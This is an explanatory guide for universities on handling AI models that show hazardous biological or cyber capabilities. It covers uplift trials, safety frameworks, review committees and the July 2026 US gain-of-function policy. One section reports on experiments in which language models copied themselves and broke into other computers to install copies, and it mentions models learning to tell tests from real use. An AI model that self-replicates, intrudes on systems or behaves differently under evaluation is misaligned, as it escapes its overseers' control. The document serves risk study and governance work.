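# How universities and public research institutes should respond when an AI model shows hazardous capabilities

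## What is a hazardous capability, and how does a university lab come to find one?

Universities and public research institutes build, adapt and test AI models in nearly every branch of science. Some turn out to have abilities that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, attack computer systems or do other serious harm. The largest AI companies have written rules for what to do when they find such an ability, but most universities have not. An academic lab that finds one has to piece together a response from rules on biosafety, export control and publishing that mostly concern other things.

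In an invented case, a doctoral student in a protein engineering group fine-tunes a public protein model (trains it further) on the group's own measurements to predict which changes make an enzyme more stable. Before writing up the work, she runs the model through standard benchmarks. One tests how well a model ranks protein variants by toxicity, and hers beats every published score. Nobody in the group was looking for this. The paper is due in three weeks, the code is already public, and the weights (the numbers the model learned in training) are in a folder on the university's computing cluster that about forty people can open. Neither she nor her supervisor knows whether the score means anything outside the benchmark, and her supervisor doesn't know whom to ask.

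A hazardous capability is something an AI model can do that would materially help a person, or the model itself, cause serious harm. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives as examples help with chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks that could disable critical infrastructure, and the automation of AI research at a pace that safety work cannot match. It suggests treating harm as catastrophic if it involves thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Most odd benchmark results will not point to harm on that scale, but some will. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly rating of AI companies, reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across virtually every major operating system and browser and wrote working attacks on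 them, with some runs costing under $50.

Whether help is "material" depends on what the person could have done anyway. Uplift is how much more someone can do with the model than with the other tools already available. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, so a model that only matched today's chatbots could still cross its line. A lab that compares the same model with whatever is public this month might find almost no uplift. Both comparisons are defensible, but when the baseline moves, each open release raises it for the next one, and increases that each look harmless can add up to a large one.

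Dual-use research produces results with both beneficial and harmful uses. Because this includes much of biology, chemistry and computer security, regulators use narrower categories. The older US category, dual-use research of concern, covers life sciences work that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health on a broad scale. A US policy of July 2026 uses a different category, dangerous gain-of-function research.

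The student's model is a biological AI model, one trained mainly on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, to predict or design biology. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge such models by what they can do, not by which pathogens they deal with. A list of named agents can't keep up with modern biotechnology, which moves parts of organisms around to confer new traits, and it can make people feel safer than they are. (Lists still work well, they say, for controlling who may hold an actual organism.) The absence of any listed toxin from the student's data therefore doesn't show that her model is safe. But her finding would not be their first priority, because they would have evaluators start with capabilities that could help create transmissible agents, since the harm from a toxin is self-limited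 and an outbreak is not.

### Four situations

The student found a hazard in her lab's own model. Academics also find hazards in hosted models, which a company runs on its own computers and users access over the internet. They find these hazards either while testing the model or while using it for something else.

The hazard may also lie in an open-weight model that somebody else released, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, by Wei, Siegel and Henderson, describes work of this kind at Princeton University and the company Scale AI on Evo 2, a model of DNA whose developers had kept certain viral sequences out of its training.

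Finally, an unremarkable model may produce a dangerous result, such as a molecule, a genome, or a flaw in widely used software. Scientists can already turn model outputs into working biology. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that a Stanford team used generative AI to design a synthetic virus, the first organism not seen in nature to come from the technology.

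What the lab can do differs sharply between these situations.

| Where the hazard lies | Weights | Access | Fixes | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own model | Lab holds them, until release | Lab decides, until release | Lab can retrain or withhold the model | Lab decides |
| A hosted model | Company holds them | Company decides, and can close the lab's account | Company only | Lab decides, within any agreement with the company |
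| An open-weight model from others | Anyone can hold a copy | Nobody can restrict it | Lab can change its own copy; the developer can change the next version | Lab decides |
| A result from a model | Beside the point: the result works without them | Lab decides, while the result stays in its files | A vendor can patch software; nobody can patch a toxin | Lab decides |

Publication is the only thing the lab controls throughout. The lab controls its own model only until release, because nobody can recall an openly available model, as the University of Oxford (2025) noted when it announced research on making such models safer.

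When a lab uses a hosted model, the company also monitors what the lab does with it. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that it had disrupted five potential cases of people using its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens write that in two of them, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. The company conceded that it is hard to judge intent from the outside. A university team that tests a hosted model for hazards without telling anyone first may look much like the users in those cases.

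The rows of the table can also overlap. Of the 1,196 models in Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a database of biology models released since about September 2024, 253 are fine-tuned versions of an existing model, and 58 of those build on the ESM-2 family of protein models. The student's model is also fine-tuned from an existing one. She controls her version, but anyone can download the model it is built on. If her group's measurements are public too, withholding her weights delays another group only for as long as it takes to repeat the training.

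### What the companies have written down

A frontier safety framework is a developer's written set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and release decisions. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy followed in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

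A company sets a capability threshold, for instance the ability to help someone with basic scientific training make a known biological weapon. It tests its models against the threshold before release, and often during training and after release as well. If a model reaches the threshold, the company must secure the weights against theft and put safeguards on use, such as refusals, filters or limits on who gets access. If it can't do that in time, someone with the authority to do so must stop the release and, under some frameworks, development as well.

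All twelve documents include deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, and eleven cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven, by METR's count, commit to drawing out a model's full capabilities in testing. This is a serious gap, because a half-hearted test can make a dangerous model look safe.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and almost all scored zero on looking for kinds of danger that nobody had listed beforehand.

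These marks need some discounting because the evaluators deliberately chose an aspirational benchmark and assessed what companies had published, not what they do. Their employer, SaferAI, had also helped to write the framework of G42, which came third, and Anthropic has since replaced the version they marked. A more useful number is 54%, the score a company would get if it adopted the best provision any of the twelve already has on each criterion. On governance alone (who decides, who checks, who can object), that company would score 75%, while the actual median is 20%. This is encouraging for universities, because they can copy good governance provisions without doing any machine-learning research. The companies have been slow to copy them. For example, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

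The Future of Life Institute's reviewers reached a similar view in July 2026. They gave Anthropic's framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C-, and gave DeepSeek and Mistral an F. They found that the four leading companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models approached danger thresholds. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's safety advisory group. The reviewers could not tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' consent.

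The institute is not a neutral grader. Axios reports in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained to the reporters that the method penalises open models. But Stelling and colleagues had already seen the same weakening of commitments in successive versions of the documents.

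The law has begun to require such frameworks. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish one and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, and the European Union expects something similar from the makers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Neither rule is aimed at ordinary academic groups, and Pannu and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act exempts models used exclusively for scientific research. Even for companies, most of this was still voluntary in February 2026, when Bengio, Clare and colleagues surveyed the field in the *International AI Safety Report*.

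### What a university lacks, and what it has

METR wrote its template for developers well behind the frontier, a group that seems to include universities. Such a developer can rely on cheap benchmark tests as long as its models stay below the general ability of early-2024 frontier systems, score low on tests of hazardous knowledge, and have had no special training on chemical or biological data. A protein model fails the last condition because it is trained on biological data. A developer whose model fails any of these conditions needs more intensive tests, a review committee, an outside auditor and a duty to halt development if protections fall short. Even these measures may not be enough for biological design tools, according to a footnote in the template.

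A protein engineering group has almost none of this. It rarely has its own security staff. The shared cluster is built so that many groups can use it and exchange files easily, which is roughly the opposite of how a company would store weights it was worried about. The group's grant pays for enzymes but not for hazard testing. A lab has complete authority over the model in one row of the table above and almost none in others. It is seldom obvious who decides, because the supervisor, the head of department, the biosafety committee, the research office and the cluster's manager are each responsible for part of the decision, and may not know that the others are too. Few research institutes have settled this in a framework of their own, though Shanghai AI Laboratory has published one.

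A university lab also has some advantages over a company. The university may have a toxicologist in the next building who can judge whether the student's ranking would be of any practical use, while a company would have to hire one. An academic group also has no product launch that depends on the answer, and it can report a hazard in a company's model that the company might prefer to play down. Because academic groups usually share their work openly, other people can find their mistakes.

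The same habit explains why the student's code was public before anybody ran the toxicity benchmark. Academia rewards whoever publishes first, which puts pressure on labs much as competition does on companies. A six-month delay can lose a student the main result of a thesis. The group's membership also matters, because just showing a file to a colleague from another country can raise an export control question. Many groups have students from several countries, and about 29% of the models in Epoch AI's database whose organisations it could identify came from cross-border collaborations. Epoch AI thinks the true share is higher.

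So far, academic groups have seldom checked their models for hazardous capabilities. Pannu and colleagues record that more than 100 people, many of them academic developers of biological models, have signed voluntary commitments to evaluate their systems for safety and security problems before release. Epoch AI found a documented risk assessment for only 2.5% of the models in its database, and a test for risky abilities for 2.3%. Most of the models with either one are frontier language models. About 95% of frontier language models have safeguards, compared with 1.4% of the other models. A language model extracted most of this information from the papers, so a group that discussed the risks without writing anything down is counted as having done nothing. The figures are therefore probably too low, but they are unlikely to be too low by a factor of ten.

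### Why small models can matter

Academic models are small, but not too small to worry about. Most of those in Epoch AI's database have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, and Evo 2, one of the largest, has 40 billion. Training one takes between a day on a single graphics processor and, for the largest, several million dollars' worth of computing. Even the largest runs are about a hundred times smaller than those behind frontier language models. Universities made the vast majority of the publicly documented models, as one would expect at those prices.

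In this field, however, a model's size is a poor guide to how hazardous it is. Epoch AI judges that progress depends more on the availability and quality of data than on computing power, and suspects that this is even truer of the abilities that matter for misuse. A narrow model also needs to be good at only one task. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from NTI, a US nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a benchmarking study in which specialised models beat general-purpose DNA models at predicting gene expression, although fine-tuning may close the gap. Rules based on computing power will tend to miss such models. The 2023 US executive order required developers to report biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a threshold that only the largest would have crossed. The next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

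Running a specialised biological model used to require a computational biologist. It now requires less expertise, because coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex take general directions and then write, run and debug the code that operates the model.

Academics do not always release everything about their models. Of the models in Epoch AI's database, 58% have public code for running them and 46% have public training data, but only 23% have open weights. Withholding the weights is a weaker barrier than it would be for a frontier language model, because these models cost little to train. A group with the data, a description of the method and a modest budget can train its own copy.

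Openness is also common among the tools of highest concern. The *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, a project of the US policy research organisation RAND, builds on an earlier index of 57 leading tools. That index rated 13 tools "Red", meaning high concern, and another 15 "Amber", meaning that they should be assessed case by case. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, 61.5% of the Red tools, or eight of the 13, were fully open source.

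None of this makes the typical academic model dangerous. Epoch AI marked 72 models as notable, for reasons such as heavy citation or a prominent research group behind them. Corporations account for a much larger share of these than of the database as a whole, so the most influential work often comes from outside universities. But the student in the protein group, with three weeks left, has an unusual model that has just beaten every published score on a toxicity benchmark.

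## How can the lab tell whether the danger is real?

Several steps lie between the student's benchmark score and any harm. The score has to reflect a real ability rather than a flaw in the test. The ability has to go beyond what people can already get elsewhere. And somebody with bad intentions has to obtain the model, run it, understand the output, make the substance and get it to a victim. Showing that one step holds does little to show that the next one does. A model can top a benchmark because the test proteins were in its training data, and a model with a real and new ability may be useless to a person who can't make a protein.

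Whether the danger is real depends mostly on whether the model can do the task, whether it adds anything to what search engines and other models already provide, and whether a real attacker could use the result.

The student can answer the first question fairly easily. She checks whether the benchmark's proteins, or close relatives of them, appear in her training data, and whether some trivial rule scores nearly as well as her model. If her result holds up, she runs the same test on the public model she started from and on the best open alternatives. If the original public model does almost as well as hers, her fine-tuning has added little, and restricting access to her weights would protect little. She should choose the comparison before she sees the results, because a lab that picks its baseline afterwards can usually find one that gives the answer it wants. *Principles and Guidelines for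 Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term for a related reason. The word implies that the AI helped, and different research communities use it for different questions.

She needs the toxicologist in the next building to answer the third question. The answer also depends on who the attacker is. Much of the published evidence concerns chatbots and novices, but a protein model's rankings may be of little use to a novice and very useful to a trained biochemist.

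### Virology on the screen and at the bench

Virology has the best-documented gap between test scores and actual harm. In 2025 Götting and colleagues released the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the respondent must pick all the true statements and no false ones, so guessing seldom works. Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues, and they got about 22% right. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialities.

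That result is history now, and it has changed what such a test is good for. As long as models did worse than experts, a low score was some reassurance. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so, as METR (2026) argues, benchmarks alone no longer suffice for judging the risk. A high score doesn't establish a danger either. The test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore treats it as a measure of risk-relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from beginning to end. (That document counts 279 questions in the full test and uses only the 107 that need no image, so a lab should check which version lies behind any score it compares itself with.)

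A person with a model may do better or worse than the model alone. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy did the written questions, and 47 with programming experience did longer computing tasks. Accuracy rose from about 5% without the models to over 17% with them. On the Virology Capabilities Test it rose from 5.1% to 27.7%, which is above the experts' average, although the experts had at most half an hour for each question. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the most out of the models.

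The UK government's AI Security Institute found something similar for written plans. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone.

None of these people had to make anything work in a laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 had the internet, and the other group of 77 also had frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic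 sequence. The people who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but the difference was not statistically significant on any task. People with models tended to get further before they failed. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

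The null result applies to a narrow question. The tasks were easier than a real attack because the investigators supplied the laboratory and materials and set each task separately, so nobody had to combine them into one project. But 40% of the group with models never uploaded an image, and a determined attacker might learn to use a model better than a volunteer does. Heavier use didn't predict success in this trial, though AISI mentions internal studies in which it did. The trial also tested novices with general chatbots, so it doesn't show what an expert could do with a specialised biological model. The chatbots were mostly those available in June 2025, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added only towards the end, and all of them are now far behind the frontier.

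The age of the models matters more than it first appeared. One explanation for the low success rates was tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that text can't convey. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) used the participants' notebooks and chat transcripts to re-examine how they chose their materials and method, a step that required no hands-on skill. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had asked for both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, which raises the success rate among people who chose correctly from 21% to 41%. The models had often given bad advice, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

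That reanalysis came from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose staff helped to write the Virology Capabilities Test and have argued that tacit knowledge is overrated. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) point out in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that beginners can learn basic bench techniques within weeks, while the judgement to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years, and that people treat the two as the same. The trial partly supports them, since more than half of the novices learned to grow cells without any AI. But hardly anyone finished the core tasks in eight weeks, so inexperience was still an obstacle, at least with the help then available.

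Success in a laboratory does not lead directly to an outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what it would mean if a future repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is an informed guess, but there is no better evidence on how laboratory success affects the likelihood of an outbreak, and nobody can run an experiment to find out.

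### Reading a small trial

Suppose a lab runs its own trial on a harmless task, with these invented numbers. Fifty people work without the model and 10 of them succeed. Fifty others work with it and 16 succeed. The success rates are 20% and 32%, so the gain is 12 percentage points. The standard error of that gain, which measures how much it would vary from one such trial to another by luck alone, is

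√(0.20 × 0.80 / 50 + 0.32 × 0.68 / 50) ≈ 0.087,

or 8.7 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about −5 to +29 points.

The interval includes both zero and a gain of 20 points, which would double the success rate, so the lab can't claim either that the model helped or that it made no difference. If the lab had decided beforehand that a doubling would be serious, its trial has neither shown a serious effect nor ruled one out. Even if the true gain were 12 points, a trial of this size would detect it only a little more than a quarter of the time.

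Larger groups with the same success rates would narrow the interval:

| People in each group | 95% interval for the gain | What the lab could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −5 to +29 points | Perhaps no effect, perhaps a serious one |
| 200 | +3 to +21 points | The model helps, and a doubling is just possible |
| 1,000 | +8 to +16 points | The model helps, but by less than a doubling |

Hong and colleagues ran a trial with 153 people. They had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI models and 40% with them, but both were near 6%, which left too few successes to compare. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They then pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that AI makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest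 benefit fits the data best, but the data are also consistent with no benefit, and a more than 2.6-fold improvement is unlikely. This is more useful than reporting "no significant difference", although they chose the pooled analysis after the results were in.

Few academic groups could afford to do better. The Hong trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to a METR post by one of the trial's investigators. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Recruitment is slow too. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a later trial that compared a pre-release model against internet access across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its organisers invited more than 7,000 people and got 527 usable teams, divided among four subjects and three experimental groups. A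 university lab that can recruit only 50 people should publish the uncertainty interval and shouldn't let anyone quote the result as proof that the model is safe.

### The models that copied themselves

An academic finding can also claim more danger than its evidence supports. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves without human help. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, connected each model to software that let it plan and type commands on a computer, told it to make a running copy of itself on the same machine, and left it alone. A copy counted only if it worked and ran separately from the original. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B in 9 of 10. OpenAI and Google had recently reported that their stronger models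 could not do this.

The experiment showed that the models could do the task as set, though with ten attempts each the rates are rough (5 successes out of 10 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters). But a competent system administrator could do the same task in minutes. Each model began in a folder that held its own files, on a computer it was already allowed to control, and was told to copy itself. A model that spread against its owners' wishes would have to break into other computers, move its weights there and avoid notice. In earlier runs a model had copied itself to a second computer, but the researchers had already linked the two machines. They did not test whether a model could break in or hide, or whether it would try without an instruction. The paper nevertheless warned of an uncontrolled population of AIs that might collude against human beings.

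In a follow-up, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the Fudan group fairly replied that earlier evaluations had tested only separate parts of self-replication, while theirs tested one version of it from beginning to end. A model that can do each part may still fail to combine them. AISI tests the parts separately, and on 11 of its tasks the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to over 60% by the summer of 2025. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, because they did worst at the later stages, where they had to set themselves up on new computers and stay there.

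By May 2026, researchers had tested whether models could break into another computer and then install a working copy of a model there (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model that runs on a single graphics processor, succeeded in 33% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 has no access to its own weights, so it had to copy an open model's instead. It succeeded in 81% of attempts, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused. In one run, a model spread to three more machines in different countries in under three hours, with no human involved after the first instruction. The targets were easy, each with one simple flaw and no defences, and the models were acting on instructions.

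The Fudan claim was premature by about 17 months, and perhaps by more, since nobody has shown this capability against a defended network. Still, the experiment was an early sign of a real capability. The paper's title made a claim about losing control, but the experiment supported only a claim about copying, so a more modest title would have served the group better.

### Checking without adding to the danger

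Pan and colleagues moved their tests to an isolated machine with extra security only after a model had copied itself from one networked computer to another. A lab should isolate the test machine before the first test, even when it expects the model to fail.

The lab should also test on something harmless where it can. Hong's participants made a common laboratory virus that stood in for a dangerous one. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test in which OpenAI's newest model had to modify, only in simulation, the DNA of three benign organisms. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks that could serve a similar purpose for language models. The student could test how well her model ranks variants by a harmless property that is about as hard to predict as toxicity. The results are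 useful only to the extent that the harmless task resembles the real one, and someone who knows the real task has to judge how close the resemblance is.

Before the first run, the lab should write down which result will end the test. The test only needs to settle whether the model is dangerous, so once the model has passed the mark, further runs only add hazardous output to the disk. The lab should also write down how hard it will try before it calls the model safe, because a low score may not reflect what the model can do. AISI raised a leading model's score on one set of cyber tasks by nearly 10 percentage points by improving the software around it, and Bengio and colleagues report that language models have become better at distinguishing a test from real use. Writing the rule down early also makes it harder for the lab to change the pass mark to suit its results. Hong's team lowered the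 pass mark for one task after the trial had ended, which was defensible because nobody analysing the data yet knew who had been in which group.

The lab should control the model's outputs more tightly than its score, because a ranked list of toxic variants might help an attacker a lot, while knowing that the model ranks them well would help little. The student can have the computer save the score and discard the list, and she and her supervisor can keep both to themselves. They shouldn't paste examples into a company's chatbot to ask whether the examples look dangerous. AISI keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret even when it publishes the results.

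Making the top-ranked proteins and testing them would be the surest way to find out whether the model's predictions hold, but it could also produce new toxins. Nobody should test a hazardous prediction in the laboratory until a review body has approved the work, even if the lab already has permission to work with related material.

Outside experts help because the lab has an interest in the answer, since an alarming result makes a better paper and a reassuring one lets the release go ahead on time. Hong and colleagues had approval from an ethics board and consulted an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which assessed the risks of publishing and then authorised it. Two of the trial's funders, one of them an association of frontier AI companies, each had a seat on the advisory board, which isn't ideal. For a small lab, consulting even one toxicologist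 and one professional model tester would be much better than consulting no one. Government institutes can sometimes test a model too.

### Acting before the proof arrives

AI abilities grow quickly, but evidence about their risks comes slowly, a problem Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". In 2025, several companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. METR thinks companies should build safeguards before a trial shows the need for them, since good ones take months to develop. It would tolerate a few months of higher risk between trials, but only if the company can tighten the safeguards after release. A university can't do that once it has published a model's weights, so the argument for caution before release is stronger for an open academic model than for a hosted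 commercial one.

False alarms also do harm. The Hong result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had tried to predict it, and several of them lowered their estimates of the risk. Anyone relying on the benchmarks alone would have expected a much larger effect. Safeguards based on exaggerated fears block legitimate questions, which biologists are the most likely to ask. A public warning may draw attention to a little-known model. A student may also lose her main result to a rival because of a flaw in a benchmark.

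These arguments mostly concern different actions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Moving the weights out of a folder that forty people can open takes an afternoon, and the lab can undo it the next day. Delaying the release by a month is a bigger burden but is also reversible. Releasing the model can't be undone, nor can announcing that it is dangerous, so either step needs much better evidence than a benchmark score. In three weeks the student can find out whether her score is real and whether the public model scores as well, and she can ask a toxicologist how much a better ranking would help somebody who meant harm. She can't run a trial in that time, but she doesn't need one to keep the weights private while she investigates.

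## Which review bodies can examine the finding?

The student and her supervisor can keep the weights private without anyone's permission. For anything beyond that, they would like someone outside the group, with some authority in the university, to review the result and tell them what they may do next. US universities already have committees that can approve or refuse research, but each grew out of an older concern, such as the abuse of patients or the first experiments with recombinant DNA, and none was designed to review trained models.

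### Ethics boards

The institutional review board (IRB), the committee most academics know, protects people who take part in research. Under the US regulation called the Common Rule, it reviews studies in which investigators collect data from living people or use private information that identifies them. The federal health department and 15 other agencies adopted the rule in 1991, according to the Federal Register notice on its revision. A board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, demand changes or reject it.

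An IRB has no authority over the student's benchmark run, because it involved no people. The Hong trial had human participants, so its investigators needed ethics approval. Even then, the board's job is to consider what might happen to the volunteers. Under the Common Rule, boards must not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained as a risk of the study. This is sensible, since a board could otherwise block research because it disliked where the conclusions might lead. But the same paragraph of the rule lets a board count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit. A board reviewing an uplift trial may therefore count what society learns about dangerous models as a benefit, but may not count what an attacker learns as a risk.

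Many review boards will respond to an inquiry about a modelling project within days, with a letter saying that it isn't human subjects research. The letter establishes only that the project is outside the board's jurisdiction. A lab would be misleading people if it later cited the letter as evidence that someone had reviewed the model for safety.

### Biosafety committees

An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews experiments that use recombinant or synthetic DNA and RNA. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder of biomedical research, requires one at every institution it supports that does such work. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. It decides whether the containment is good enough for the experiment, and it can refuse the work. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page, the current guidelines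 cover the creation and use of organisms and viruses that contain these molecules. A model trained on DNA sequences contains no DNA, so the guidelines don't cover it.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) introduced a draft policy in August that would extend the committees' oversight to all biohazards and cut red tape for low-risk work. The agency took comments until 19 October. The draft would cover natural agents that cause human disease, genetically modified cells, viruses and organisms other than plants, and toxins, prions and similar proteins (NIH, 2026). If the student's group decided to make her top-ranked proteins, the draft's coverage of toxins would bring that work to the committee, whether or not the method involved recombinant DNA. The draft applies only to research in laboratory settings, so a ranking on a computer would remain outside it.

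A biosafety committee can listen to a colleague's concern about something outside its remit. Its members know the local laboratories and would quickly understand why a toxicity ranking might matter. However, institutions must post the minutes of every committee meeting held since June 2025 on a public website, and NIH warns that it may release incident reports to the public in full. If a supervisor raises an unpublished hazard at a full meeting, a description of it could be published online. The supervisor would do better to speak to the biosafety officer or the committee's chair first and agree on what goes into writing.

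### The policy of July 2026

Most US research universities are about to acquire another committee. The United States Government (2026) issued its *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* with a date of 20 July, and the White House released it on 28 July. The policy bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which it defines in two parts. The work must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent, and it must be capable of significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes are:

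1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules;
2. disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or the effect of a vaccine against it;
3. making it resistant to useful drugs or other interventions, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
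6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it;
7. creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent.

The term covers any microorganism or infectious material that can harm a living thing, any component of such a microorganism or material, and toxins of biological origin. There is no list of agents.

Before applying for federal money, the investigator must decide whether the proposed work is DGOF research, or "potential" DGOF research that could lead to one of the seven outcomes, and attest to the answer in writing. If she thinks it may be either, she takes it to the institutional review entity (IRE), a committee of at least five people with enough expertise in the life sciences to review such work. The policy encourages universities to add biosafety committee members and local residents, and it bars anyone with a conflict of interest. The investigator and the IRE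 analyse the risks and benefits together. If a funding agency is interested in the proposal, they also write a plan to change the experiments so that no DGOF research takes place.

An IRE can't approve the work by itself. Its analysis goes to a single federal review body, independent of the investigators, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The funding agency then decides. The federal body may also audit up to a quarter of all negative attestations each year, so an investigator who answers "no" may well have to justify that answer.

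These duties continue after the grant arrives. An investigator whose work starts to look like potential DGOF research must halt it, do the risk analysis with the IRE and inform the agency. If the work may be actual DGOF research, she must stop immediately and notify the agency, the IRE and the university's designated contact person within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report it, she can lose her current federal funding and her eligibility for more for up to five years. The policy also allows agencies to treat one researcher's violation as the university's, and makes compliance "material" to federal payments. That term comes from the False Claims Act, under which the government can recover three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes false statements to get federal money.

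It isn't entirely clear which universities need an IRE. One passage requires an IRE at institutions whose federally funded research has the potential for DGOF, while another requires any institution with federal life sciences funding to have one within 180 days. On the broader reading, nearly every research university in the country needs one by the second half of January 2027.

The text also gives agencies two different deadlines for publishing guidance, 180 days in one place and 120 in another. The 120-day deadline, which also applies to the list of "entities of concern" discussed below, passed in the second half of November. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from late July, keeps projects already flagged as potential DGOF research on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence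 and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), dated 16 November, treats implementation as still under way and mentions neither agency guidance nor a published list. A university setting up its IRE this winter should check with each of its funders before relying on its own reading of the text.

### What the 2024 policy did about computing

The July policy replaced one from May 2024 on dual-use research of concern and on pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The 2024 policy required researchers to seek review when their work involved both a listed agent and a listed kind of risky experiment. It also covered work that could make a pathogen more likely to cause a pandemic. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that it vastly expanded the work needing review and substantially added to institutions' burdens. NIH planned to apply it from 6 May 2025, but President Trump ordered its replacement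 that month, so universities had little chance to find out how it worked.

Its guidance on computing was brief and voluntary, with no penalty for universities that ignored it. It encouraged institutions to oversee in silico research (research done purely by computer) that could produce models directly enabling someone to design a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential or a new biological agent or toxin. A research office that wanted to examine the student's model could still have cited this federal recommendation, and her model might well have fitted the description if the score is real.

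The 2026 policy contains no such recommendation. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* reports that the policy instead commits the White House science office to convening a group of agencies to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. Labs can't submit a model to that group for review.

### "Purely computational" research

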